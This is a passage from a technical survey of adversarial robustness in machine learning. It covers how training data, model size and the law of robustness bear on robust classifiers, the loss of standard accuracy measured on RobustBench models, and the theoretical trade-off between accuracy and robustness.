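More training data helps somewhat against image changes that do not target a particular model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 published vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used ImageNet pictures altered with random colour changes, geometric overlays, inserted objects and common corruptions such as blur, as well as artistic renditions of the same classes. The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images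 that a model gets wrong after the change.

On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images. But the models trained on more images were usually larger as well. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in images accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters for 12.5. Between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, the 3.2-point estimate implies a total reduction of about 13 points, and the 0.46-point estimate only about 2.

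Careful selection of training images may matter more than their number. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million curated images, and 10.3% of the attacks on it succeeded. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close to this result but did not beat it. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation. None of the attacks used gradients, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the same trends hold for attacks that do.

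### Other uses of additional computation

Diffusion models can contribute their internal representations to robust training as well as generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, which are partly robust. Adding this objective to adversarial training consistently improved results across several datasets and settings.

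Developers can also use more computation when running the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this made models that process both images and text more robust to strong attacks. It works only if training has already enabled the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs, so the extra computation supplements robust training rather than replacing it.

For text classifiers, adversarial training may require less computation relative to the original training as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers from Pythia, a family of open language models, until an automated search for disruptive text succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. The computation needed grew as the 0.60 power of the number of parameters, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of the original training computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest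 model to 0.03% for the largest. These shares are much smaller than in image classification, where adversarial training multiplies the whole training computation. The strength of the training attack still mattered, since no model reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that tries random tokens.

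## Why robust models may need more parameters

Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier had 366 million parameters, and the original dataset has only 50,000 training images. Theory suggests two reasons why robust models might have to be large. A model needs more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than just to fit them, and in the worst case it needs far more still to be robust on new inputs. These results set minimum sizes, and a model above the minimum can still be fragile.

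### Fitting labels and fitting them smoothly

A model with n adjustable parameters can usually match n labels exactly, just as n equations in n unknowns usually have a solution. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) cites a proof that some deep networks need only about √n parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, to match the labels of any n distinct examples.

A model that fits its training labels exactly can still change its output from +1 to −1 over a tiny distance between the training examples. The Lipschitz constant L is the greatest rate at which the output can change with the input. If a model outputs +1 on an example, its output stays positive for every perturbation of ℓ2 length below 1/L. A model that fits its labels with a small L is therefore robust around every training example.

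### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on L. Take n random examples with d input values each and labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise, and σ² is the average squared error that remains even for someone who predicts the mean label at every input. A model whose training error is σ² − κ, for some positive κ, has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, every such model with p parameters satisfies

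$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A fit with L close to 1 needs about nd parameters, which is d times the usual count of n.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions: any function that changes slowly takes almost the same value on almost all inputs. Formally, every function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

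$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

for a constant c. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property, and so do Gaussian inputs of typical length 1. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the chance that f differs from its mean by 0.1 or more is below one in two million.

With random labels of +1 and −1 and an exact fit, the argument runs as follows.

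1. Fix one function f before drawing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. Suppose it is +1. By isoperimetry, f reaches +1 on a random input with a probability of order exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants.
2. About half of the n examples have the label +1, and f must reach +1 on all of them. The probability of this is of order exp(−nd/L²).
3. If the model class contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least of order nd/L².
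4. A class with p parameters of limited size behaves like a finite class, because a fine grid of parameter settings comes close to every function in it. For this grid, log N is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. So p must be at least of order nd/L².

Since a smooth function is nearly constant, the model has to store each training example as an exception. Bubeck and Sellke's matching construction does this by placing a small bump at every example, which takes d numbers for its position and one for its label, or n(d + 1) in total. Away from the bumps, this function is almost no use for predicting the labels of new inputs. The law also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, for example one for each class, where a smooth function can take a different value on each class.

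Distilling a large network into a small one improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network, so the law still applies. The law no longer applies if training stops before the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke connect this with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping preserves robust accuracy.

The limit on parameter size is necessary in general, because a single number with enough digits could encode many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with unlimited weights that violates the law. For two-layer networks, the limit is unnecessary, at least with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. In the preprint *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves that such a network with m hidden units has L of at least order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Each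 ReLU unit bends the function along its own hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A small L therefore limits the size of every bend, regardless of the weights.

### What the law suggests for image datasets

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Bartoldson and colleagues' compute-optimal network has only 79 million parameters, yet it had higher robust accuracy than Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million. This does not contradict the law, because nd only roughly indicates the size a real network needs.

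The greatest uncertainty is the dimension, d. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant d may be an effective dimension far below the number of pixels. The table shows the number of training images multiplied by several assumed values of d, using Bubeck and Sellke's image counts for MNIST and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Images | Assumed dimension | Images × dimension |
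|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (all values) | 154 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 40 | 560 million |

Bubeck and Sellke compare the lower range with an MNIST experiment by Mądry and colleagues. In that experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The lower range fits these results loosely, but much better than the classical count of 60,000 parameters does.

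For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in an image. They conclude that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the largest robustly trained networks had at most about one billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, and with that figure the networks of 2021 were already large enough. Using the usual ImageNet training set, with 1.28 million images, would lower both estimates by another factor of ten. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

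The law applies only to models that fit some of the label noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the error of good ordinary classifiers as the noise level, which would be a few per cent on MNIST. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model saw most of its 300 million generated images only once or twice, so it may never have fitted the noise in those images' labels. If it had, the law's nd would be more than 900 billion.

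The constants are also loose. In Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite model classes, the proven lower bound on L is about a hundredth of κ√(nd/log N). With log N = n and d = 3,072, the theorem guarantees only that L is at least 0.55κ, which rules out very little.

The figure of nd parameters is also for much stronger robustness than researchers usually require. The law assumes inputs of length about 1, so L = 1 means withstanding perturbations about as long as the input itself. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 1/55 of that. A model that fits labels of ±1 with L = 55 can withstand such a perturbation. With all constants set to one, the law permits L = 55 at p = n, or 50,000 parameters. Measuring lengths from the average image instead of from black would raise this parameter count somewhat, but it would stay far below the nd figure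 of 154 million.

### How the requirement grows with the perturbation

Kim and colleagues ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to give the correct label everywhere within a given perturbation radius of each training example, for any dataset of n examples. This number depends on ρ, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Their analysis needs neither noise nor a Lipschitz constant.

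When ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters are enough, as in ordinary fitting. For larger ρ, there is a dataset for which the first hidden layer must have at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) units. With the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and ρ = 0.5, that is 768 units and 2.4 million weights in the first layer alone. The upper bound for the same case is of order nd²ρ⁴, or about 30 billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The worst-case requirement could lie anywhere between these values, and CIFAR-10 itself may need fewer parameters than the worst dataset of its size.

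### Without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, in whichever norm measures the perturbations. They keep the noisy labels and the limit on parameter size. Under these conditions L is at least of order √(n/p), so the factor d disappears. They infer that about as many parameters as examples may be enough. The theorem allows this but does not prove it, because a weaker lower bound does not show that small models succeed.

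Their second bound states that L is at least of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. As more examples fill a bounded region, those with conflicting noisy labels get closer together. The region fills up only when n is exponentially large in d. For CIFAR-10, if d counts all 3,072 input values, n^(1/d) is 1.004. Even for 14 million images with an effective dimension of 40, it is only about 1.5.

### A version for classifiers

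A classifier's predicted label jumps at the decision boundary, so the classifier has no useful Lipschitz constant. The scores behind the label do have one, but multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the constant by ten without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label.

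Their theorem assumes isoperimetry and a finite class of classifiers, where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers. It also assumes that even the best classifier in the class makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than the best classifier's error on new data by a fixed amount, then for large d and p ≥ n its stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)). High stability again requires about nd parameters.

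For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar bound on normalised co-stability, which is the average size of the score that decides between two classes, divided by that score's Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the score does not change normalised co-stability, which is never larger than S.

Both measures are averages. A classifier can have a high average distance from inputs to the boundary while many inputs lie close to it, so S does not determine robust accuracy at a particular budget.

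### Robustness on new inputs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, show that about nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to robustly classify n well-separated training examples of dimension d. But robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even when a linear classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly.

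Their proof uses a grid of points on a flat surface.

1. Divide each of the first d − 1 coordinates into K values, spaced at least 2ε apart, and set the last coordinate to 1/2. This gives K^(d−1) grid points.
2. Move each point very slightly up or down along the last coordinate. Points moved up belong to one class and points moved down to the other. A linear classifier that checks whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2 is always correct.
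3. An adversary with a budget just below ε can move any point back to the surface. A robust network must therefore give each original grid point the label of its shifted copy.
4. The ups and downs can follow any pattern. If networks of a certain size could handle every pattern, their VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1). But the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so these networks must be exponentially large.

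A further counting argument extends the result to networks with a small robust error rate. Their size must be at least of order (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6). For ε = 0.1, this is about 10 million at d = 61 and 95 trillion at d = 121. The proof uses no property of networks except their VC dimension, so the result also covers many other kinds of model.

The theorem shows that some pattern of labels is this hard. The labels in such a pattern vary irregularly from one grid point to the next, so no learner could predict them without seeing most of the grid. Photographs of cats and lorries have far more structure. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, a model size roughly exponential in k is enough, although in the worst case it is also necessary.

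They conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy more because of limited expressive power than because of weak training algorithms. Results on CIFAR-10 count against this as the main explanation. Wang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of one network design from 57% to 71% by using generated images and training for longer, without adding parameters.

### Why a large model can still be fragile

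A model can have enough parameters for a smooth fit and still learn a rough one. For example, the network that Carmon and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had no robust accuracy. Von Berg and colleagues also cite work by Bombari and colleagues in which overparameterisation is enough for a smooth fit in one simplified model of neural networks but not in another.

Even a smooth fit does not guarantee low robust error on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model has Lipschitz constant L and training loss a, and the perturbations have length at most r, its robust training loss is at most (√a + Lr)². On new data, no model can have an average squared loss below the noise level σ². With a = 0.01, Lr = 0.05 and σ² = 0.10, the robust training loss is at most 0.0225, while the robust test loss is at least 0.10. A smoother fit with the same training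 loss has a larger guaranteed gap.

Experiments on width have had mixed results. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width and then levelled off. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary using adversarial attacks, which can overestimate it, and the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy.

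In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend in 34-layer WideResNets trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. They measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its label is both correct and stable. As the networks became wider, standard accuracy improved but stability fell steadily. A network five times the basic width had slightly higher robust accuracy than one ten times as wide as the basic network, which has roughly four times as many parameters as the narrower one.

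The two experiments used different training methods and measures of stability, so their results can both be correct. Wu, Chen and colleagues used the same weight on the robustness term of the loss at every width. Their analysis of very wide networks predicts that the output then becomes more sensitive to the input as width grows. When they increased the weight for wider networks, robustness improved. Developers who tune this weight on a small network and reuse it on a large one can therefore lose much of the benefit of the extra parameters.

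## How much standard accuracy robust models lose

Even with extra computation, images and parameters, a robust model usually makes more mistakes on unmodified inputs than an ordinary one. How many more is often hard to tell from published results, because papers on robust training compare a new model with earlier robust models and rarely give the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. A robust model with a standard accuracy of 84% could therefore have lost two points or ten. Robustness researchers favour very large WideResNets for which nobody has published results from ordinary training, so readers often cannot look up the missing figure.

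### The loss compared with ordinary models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ("vanilla") ones. Several of its reference values come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. They include the best and median accuracy on each dataset, with and without models trained on additional data, and the best accuracy any ordinary model had reached by the robust model's year of publication. The most informative reference is an ordinary model with the same architecture, because it comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

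The table gives the mean loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models with a direct match | Loss, same architecture | Range | Loss, including approximate matches | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 15.8 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 | 6.9 to 21.5 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
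| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | −0.4 to 20.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The negative value for ImageNet means that one robust model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The values in the last column are up to twice as high as the directly matched loss because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. They are relevant when choosing between the best available models, but they overstate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself.

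### Weak points in the benchmark

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies: Bunzel used a related network because the exact one had no published result for ordinary training. The proxy for WRN-70-16 is a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel uses a higher figure, 96.0%, for WRN-28-10, which is also much smaller than WRN-70-16, so the proxy probably makes the largest models' loss look too small. The proxy also explains why the most robust ℓ2 model appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, which none of the nine directly matched ℓ2 models does.

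The proxies for CIFAR-100 seem to contain an error. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, which is 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the value used for CIFAR-10, but an ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore too high, and the directly matched figure of 14.0 points is the better estimate, although it comes from only ten models.

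Direct matches are not exact either, because the ordinary and robust models come from different training recipes. RobustBench's own ordinary WRN-28-10 has 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and using that figure as the baseline would reduce the measured accuracy loss of every robust WRN-28-10 by 1.2 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel takes some baselines from original training recipes although better recipes exist, which makes the loss look smaller.

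The CIFAR-10 list also includes five defences that later attacks broke, each with a robust accuracy below 8%. Removing them would hardly change the average standard accuracy, but one of them, a ResNet-18, has the smallest loss of any model matched directly with a baseline. Its standard accuracy is 90.84%, 2.2 points below its baseline, and its robust accuracy is 1.35%.

Bunzel's "no extra data" references also need caution. On all three datasets, the best accuracy without extra data is the same as the best accuracy overall. For ImageNet this is 91.0%, which Bunzel credits to CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text. ImageNet has class labels but no captions, so CoCa almost certainly used outside data. Bunzel does not name the models behind the two CIFAR records, and acknowledges that the website's label for additional data may be unreliable. Some of the paper's figure captions also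 contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%.

These problems affect the directly matched averages least. Those averages support a loss of several points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a larger loss on CIFAR-100, but they don't justify the two decimal places Bunzel reports.

### The most robust models on the leaderboard

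Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. This model is Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network with an added step, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An attack adapted to this step lowered the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any reliable attack has produced, so it puts the network without MeanSparse first, with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy.

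The same happened on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model with 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, which is slightly lower than the 42.66% for the network it modifies. That network, from Wang and colleagues, leads the list and has a standard accuracy of 75.22%. Classifiers that mix a robust and an ordinary network reach a standard accuracy of 80% to 85%, as a later section explains.

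The newest models on RobustBench were from 2024 when Bunzel wrote, so the leaderboard may be missing later progress. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's tables has 78.80% standard and 62.12% robust accuracy. But *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claims to raise the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points with a large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of web images.

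The most robust models also tend to have higher standard accuracy than other robust models. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the ten most robust models average 93.65% standard accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models. More data, larger networks and better training have raised both standard and robust accuracy over the years. However, robust models are still less accurate on standard inputs than ordinary models with the same architecture.

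Models with provable robustness can lose much more standard accuracy. A small certified network from 2020 has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and a standard accuracy of only 44.73%.

### How the loss changes with the budget and the number of classes

When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on the full training set, standard accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, even if the training batches also included unmodified images. Small training sets were an exception, which a later section examines. In Bunzel's averages, standard accuracy fell less with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 than with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but these budgets differ in norm as well as size.

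CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size, budget and number of training images, so comparing networks of the same architecture on both shows the effect of the number of classes. RobustBench lists five training methods with a WRN-28-10 on both datasets. The table shows how far their standard accuracies fall below Bunzel's ordinary baselines of 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

| Training method | Year | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 |
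|---|---|---|---|
| Robust pre-training on a larger labelled dataset | 2019 | 8.9 | 21.5 |
| 1 million generated images | 2021 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| 1 million generated images, different loss | 2022 | 7.4 | 17.1 |
| 20 million generated images (50 million for CIFAR-100) | 2023 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| The same numbers of images, different loss | 2024 | 3.8 | 6.9 |

Every method loses about twice as many percentage points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. But ordinary networks already make more mistakes on CIFAR-100, and with the 2023 method the proportional increase in errors is smaller there. The error rate rises by about 42% on CIFAR-100, from 19.3% to 27.4%, and almost doubles on CIFAR-10, from 4.0% to 7.6%.

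The larger accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 may not be due only to its number of classes, because it also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. Robust models lose less accuracy on average on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but ImageNet also has more images per class and half the perturbation budget.

### Which classes lose most

The average loss of accuracy can hide large differences between classes in the same dataset. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with PGD adversarial training. The adversarially trained model made many more mistakes than the ordinary one on cats and dogs, but only a few more on cars and ships.

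| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The classes that lost the most standard accuracy also gained the least robustness. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so class imbalance does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a WideResNet, on SVHN, with ℓ2 budgets and with randomized smoothing.

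Part of the disparity could come from the higher overall error, since the error rose by similar factors on cars (3.4-fold) and cats (3.1-fold). Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which the average error barely changes but the gap between the classes' error rates still grows.

The two classes are Gaussian, with means θ = (η, …, η) and −θ. The positive class has a standard deviation K > 1 times that of the negative class, which makes it harder to classify. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε moves every input value towards the other class, so the best robust linear classifier is the one that would be best for ordinary data with the means at ±(η − ε). Its weights are all equal, as in ordinary training, and only the decision threshold changes. As the means move closer together, the optimal threshold shifts towards the positive class, because inputs between the means become more likely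 to belong to the negative class.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with η = 2 and variances of 2 and 1. Their formulas give the following standard errors, where ε = 0 is ordinary training.

| Training budget ε | Harder class | Easier class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12% | 0.76% | 0.94% |
| 0.5 | 1.48% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 1.0 | 2.01% | 0.29% | 1.15% |
| 1.5 | 3.15% | 0.12% | 1.64% |

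At ε = 0.5, the average error has hardly changed, but the harder class now has three times the error of the easier one. Lower overall accuracy is therefore not the only possible reason that a robust classifier does better on easy classes. The model does not fully describe CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the errors on cars and ships as well.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose limiting how far any class's standard and robust errors may exceed the average. Robust error includes all ordinary mistakes, so giving a class more weight in the robust loss also changes its standard error. They therefore separate ordinary mistakes from mistakes that occur only under attack, and weight the two independently for each class. Three years later, *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the differences between classes as unsatisfactory, despite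 several proposed remedies.

### Adversarial examples that raise accuracy on ImageNet

Training on adversarial examples can raise standard accuracy instead of reducing it. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presented a training method called AdvProp, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading network at the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger version, B8, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%.

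Unlike the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, AdvProp minimises the sum of the losses on original and altered images, and it normalises the two kinds of image separately. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal features according to their mean and variance in the current batch. These values differ between original and altered images, so those computed from a mixed batch fit neither kind. AdvProp therefore uses a second set of normalisation layers for altered images and discards it after training. Both kinds of image share all other weights.

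Training an EfficientNet-B3 only on altered images lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. The next table compares the standard accuracy of networks trained on both altered and unaltered images, with and without separate normalisation.

| Network | Ordinary training | Both kinds, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
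| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

With separate normalisation, the ResNets gained accuracy instead of losing it. EfficientNet-B7 got most of its gain from mixing in altered images, even without separate normalisation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the network's capacity and to their small budget of at most 4/255. Earlier work that found a loss had used 16/255. The best budget depended on network size. Raising it from 1/255 to 4/255 increased B7's accuracy from 85.0% to 85.2%, but lowered that of the much smaller B0 from 77.6% to 77.1%. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the ResNet-50 experiment and measured a gain of 0.8 points, twice the original figure.

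Xie and colleagues judged AdvProp by standard accuracy and by accuracy on difficult or distorted images, such as blurred or artistically restyled ones, where the gains were larger. It was not a defence against worst-case attacks. The final network uses only the normalisation layers meant for unmodified images. When they classified unmodified images with the other set of layers, B7's accuracy fell to 83.3%. AdvProp therefore gives no reason to expect one classifier to have both high standard accuracy and strong robustness.

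### Gains on language tasks

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) also found improvements in language models, which they fine-tuned for individual tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. FreeLB adds small perturbations to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and leaves the text itself unchanged. It records the gradient for the model's parameters after each of several PGD steps, then updates the parameters once with the average of these gradients. The model thus trains on perturbations of several sizes without additional backward passes.

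FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The score rose from 88.5 to 88.8 with RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, using a combination of seven fine-tuned models for each task. On development data, single RoBERTa-large models improved most on tasks with few training examples. Their score for recognising grammatical sentences, a task with 8,500 training examples, rose from 67.6 to 71.1, while their accuracy on a task with 393,000 examples rose only from 90.2% to 90.6%.

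FreeLB also made the loss less sensitive to worst-case perturbations of the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who can perturb embeddings is stronger than one who can only change text, because it can produce embeddings that correspond to no word. This is true only if the text changes keep the embeddings within the size limit set for perturbations, and replacing a word can move its embedding further than that. Their measurements therefore show higher accuracy on ordinary text and a loss that changes less under small embedding perturbations, but they don't establish resistance to rewritten text.

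## When the data themselves set accuracy against robustness

A robust image classifier is usually several percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than an ordinary one with the same architecture. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data, no classifier can be robust without such a loss. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of photographs.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

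The proof uses a simple model of data. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 input values:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first value is a strong feature, which matches the label with probability p. The others are weak features, whose mean η is much smaller than their noise. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10) and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. A single weak feature then has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time, but the average of all the weak features almost always does.

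1. The average has mean ηy, like each weak feature, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, because the independent noise mostly cancels.
2. Its mean therefore lies η√d = 3 standard deviations from zero, on the correct side.
3. The average has the wrong sign only if the remaining noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 0.13% of the time.

An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε = 2η, here 0.108, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, a shift of about a ninth of each feature's standard deviation. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, giving them the distribution they would have under the opposite label, so their average predicts the correct label only 0.13% of the time. The adversary cannot reverse the strong feature's sign, because that would take a change of more than 1.

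| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

### Why every classifier faces the same limit

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem states that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on these data, its robust accuracy for any ε of at least 2η is at most

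$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs only the attack just described.

1. On unmodified inputs, the weak features always point to the true label, and the strong feature agrees with them with probability p. Let α be the classifier's error rate when they agree and β its error rate when they disagree. Its standard error is pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.
2. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is still right, so the classifier answers correctly only if it follows the strong feature against the weak ones. On unmodified inputs that would be a mistake, and the classifier makes it at rate β.
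3. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is wrong as well. The classifier then answers correctly only if it goes against all the features, which it does at rate α.
4. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α. Because p is at least 1/2, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ, so each additional point of standard accuracy lowers it by 19 points. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach using the strong feature alone.

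More training data cannot change this, because the theorem covers every classifier, including the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest standard error possible for the distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, by contrast, an accurate and robust classifier exists, and the learner only needs enough examples to find it. The next section covers losses of standard accuracy that also vanish with more data.

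Even a budget of η rules out near-perfect robust accuracy. With it, the adversary can move the mean of the weak features to zero for both labels. Only the strong feature then helps predict the label, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above p.

Tsipras and colleagues also compared two ways of training a linear classifier on such data, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so both accuracies equal p. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin but lets the adversary subtract ε.

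They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens, with an attack budget of 0.2. Adversarial training left weight only on the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. On the training images, it lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test figures for the robust classifier must contain an error, because its accuracy under attack (74.65%) is higher than its standard accuracy (70.05%).

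### Features that an attack can reverse

A deep network does not use pixels one at a time, so the same idea needs a broader definition of a feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average. It is non-robust if it is useful on unmodified inputs but an adversary can reverse this relationship:

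$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

Ordinary training uses any feature that helps, robust or not. A larger perturbation budget ε makes more features non-robust, so the loss of accuracy should grow with ε. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this. Standard accuracy was 92.20% without adversarial training and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with ℓ∞ training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 caused no loss.

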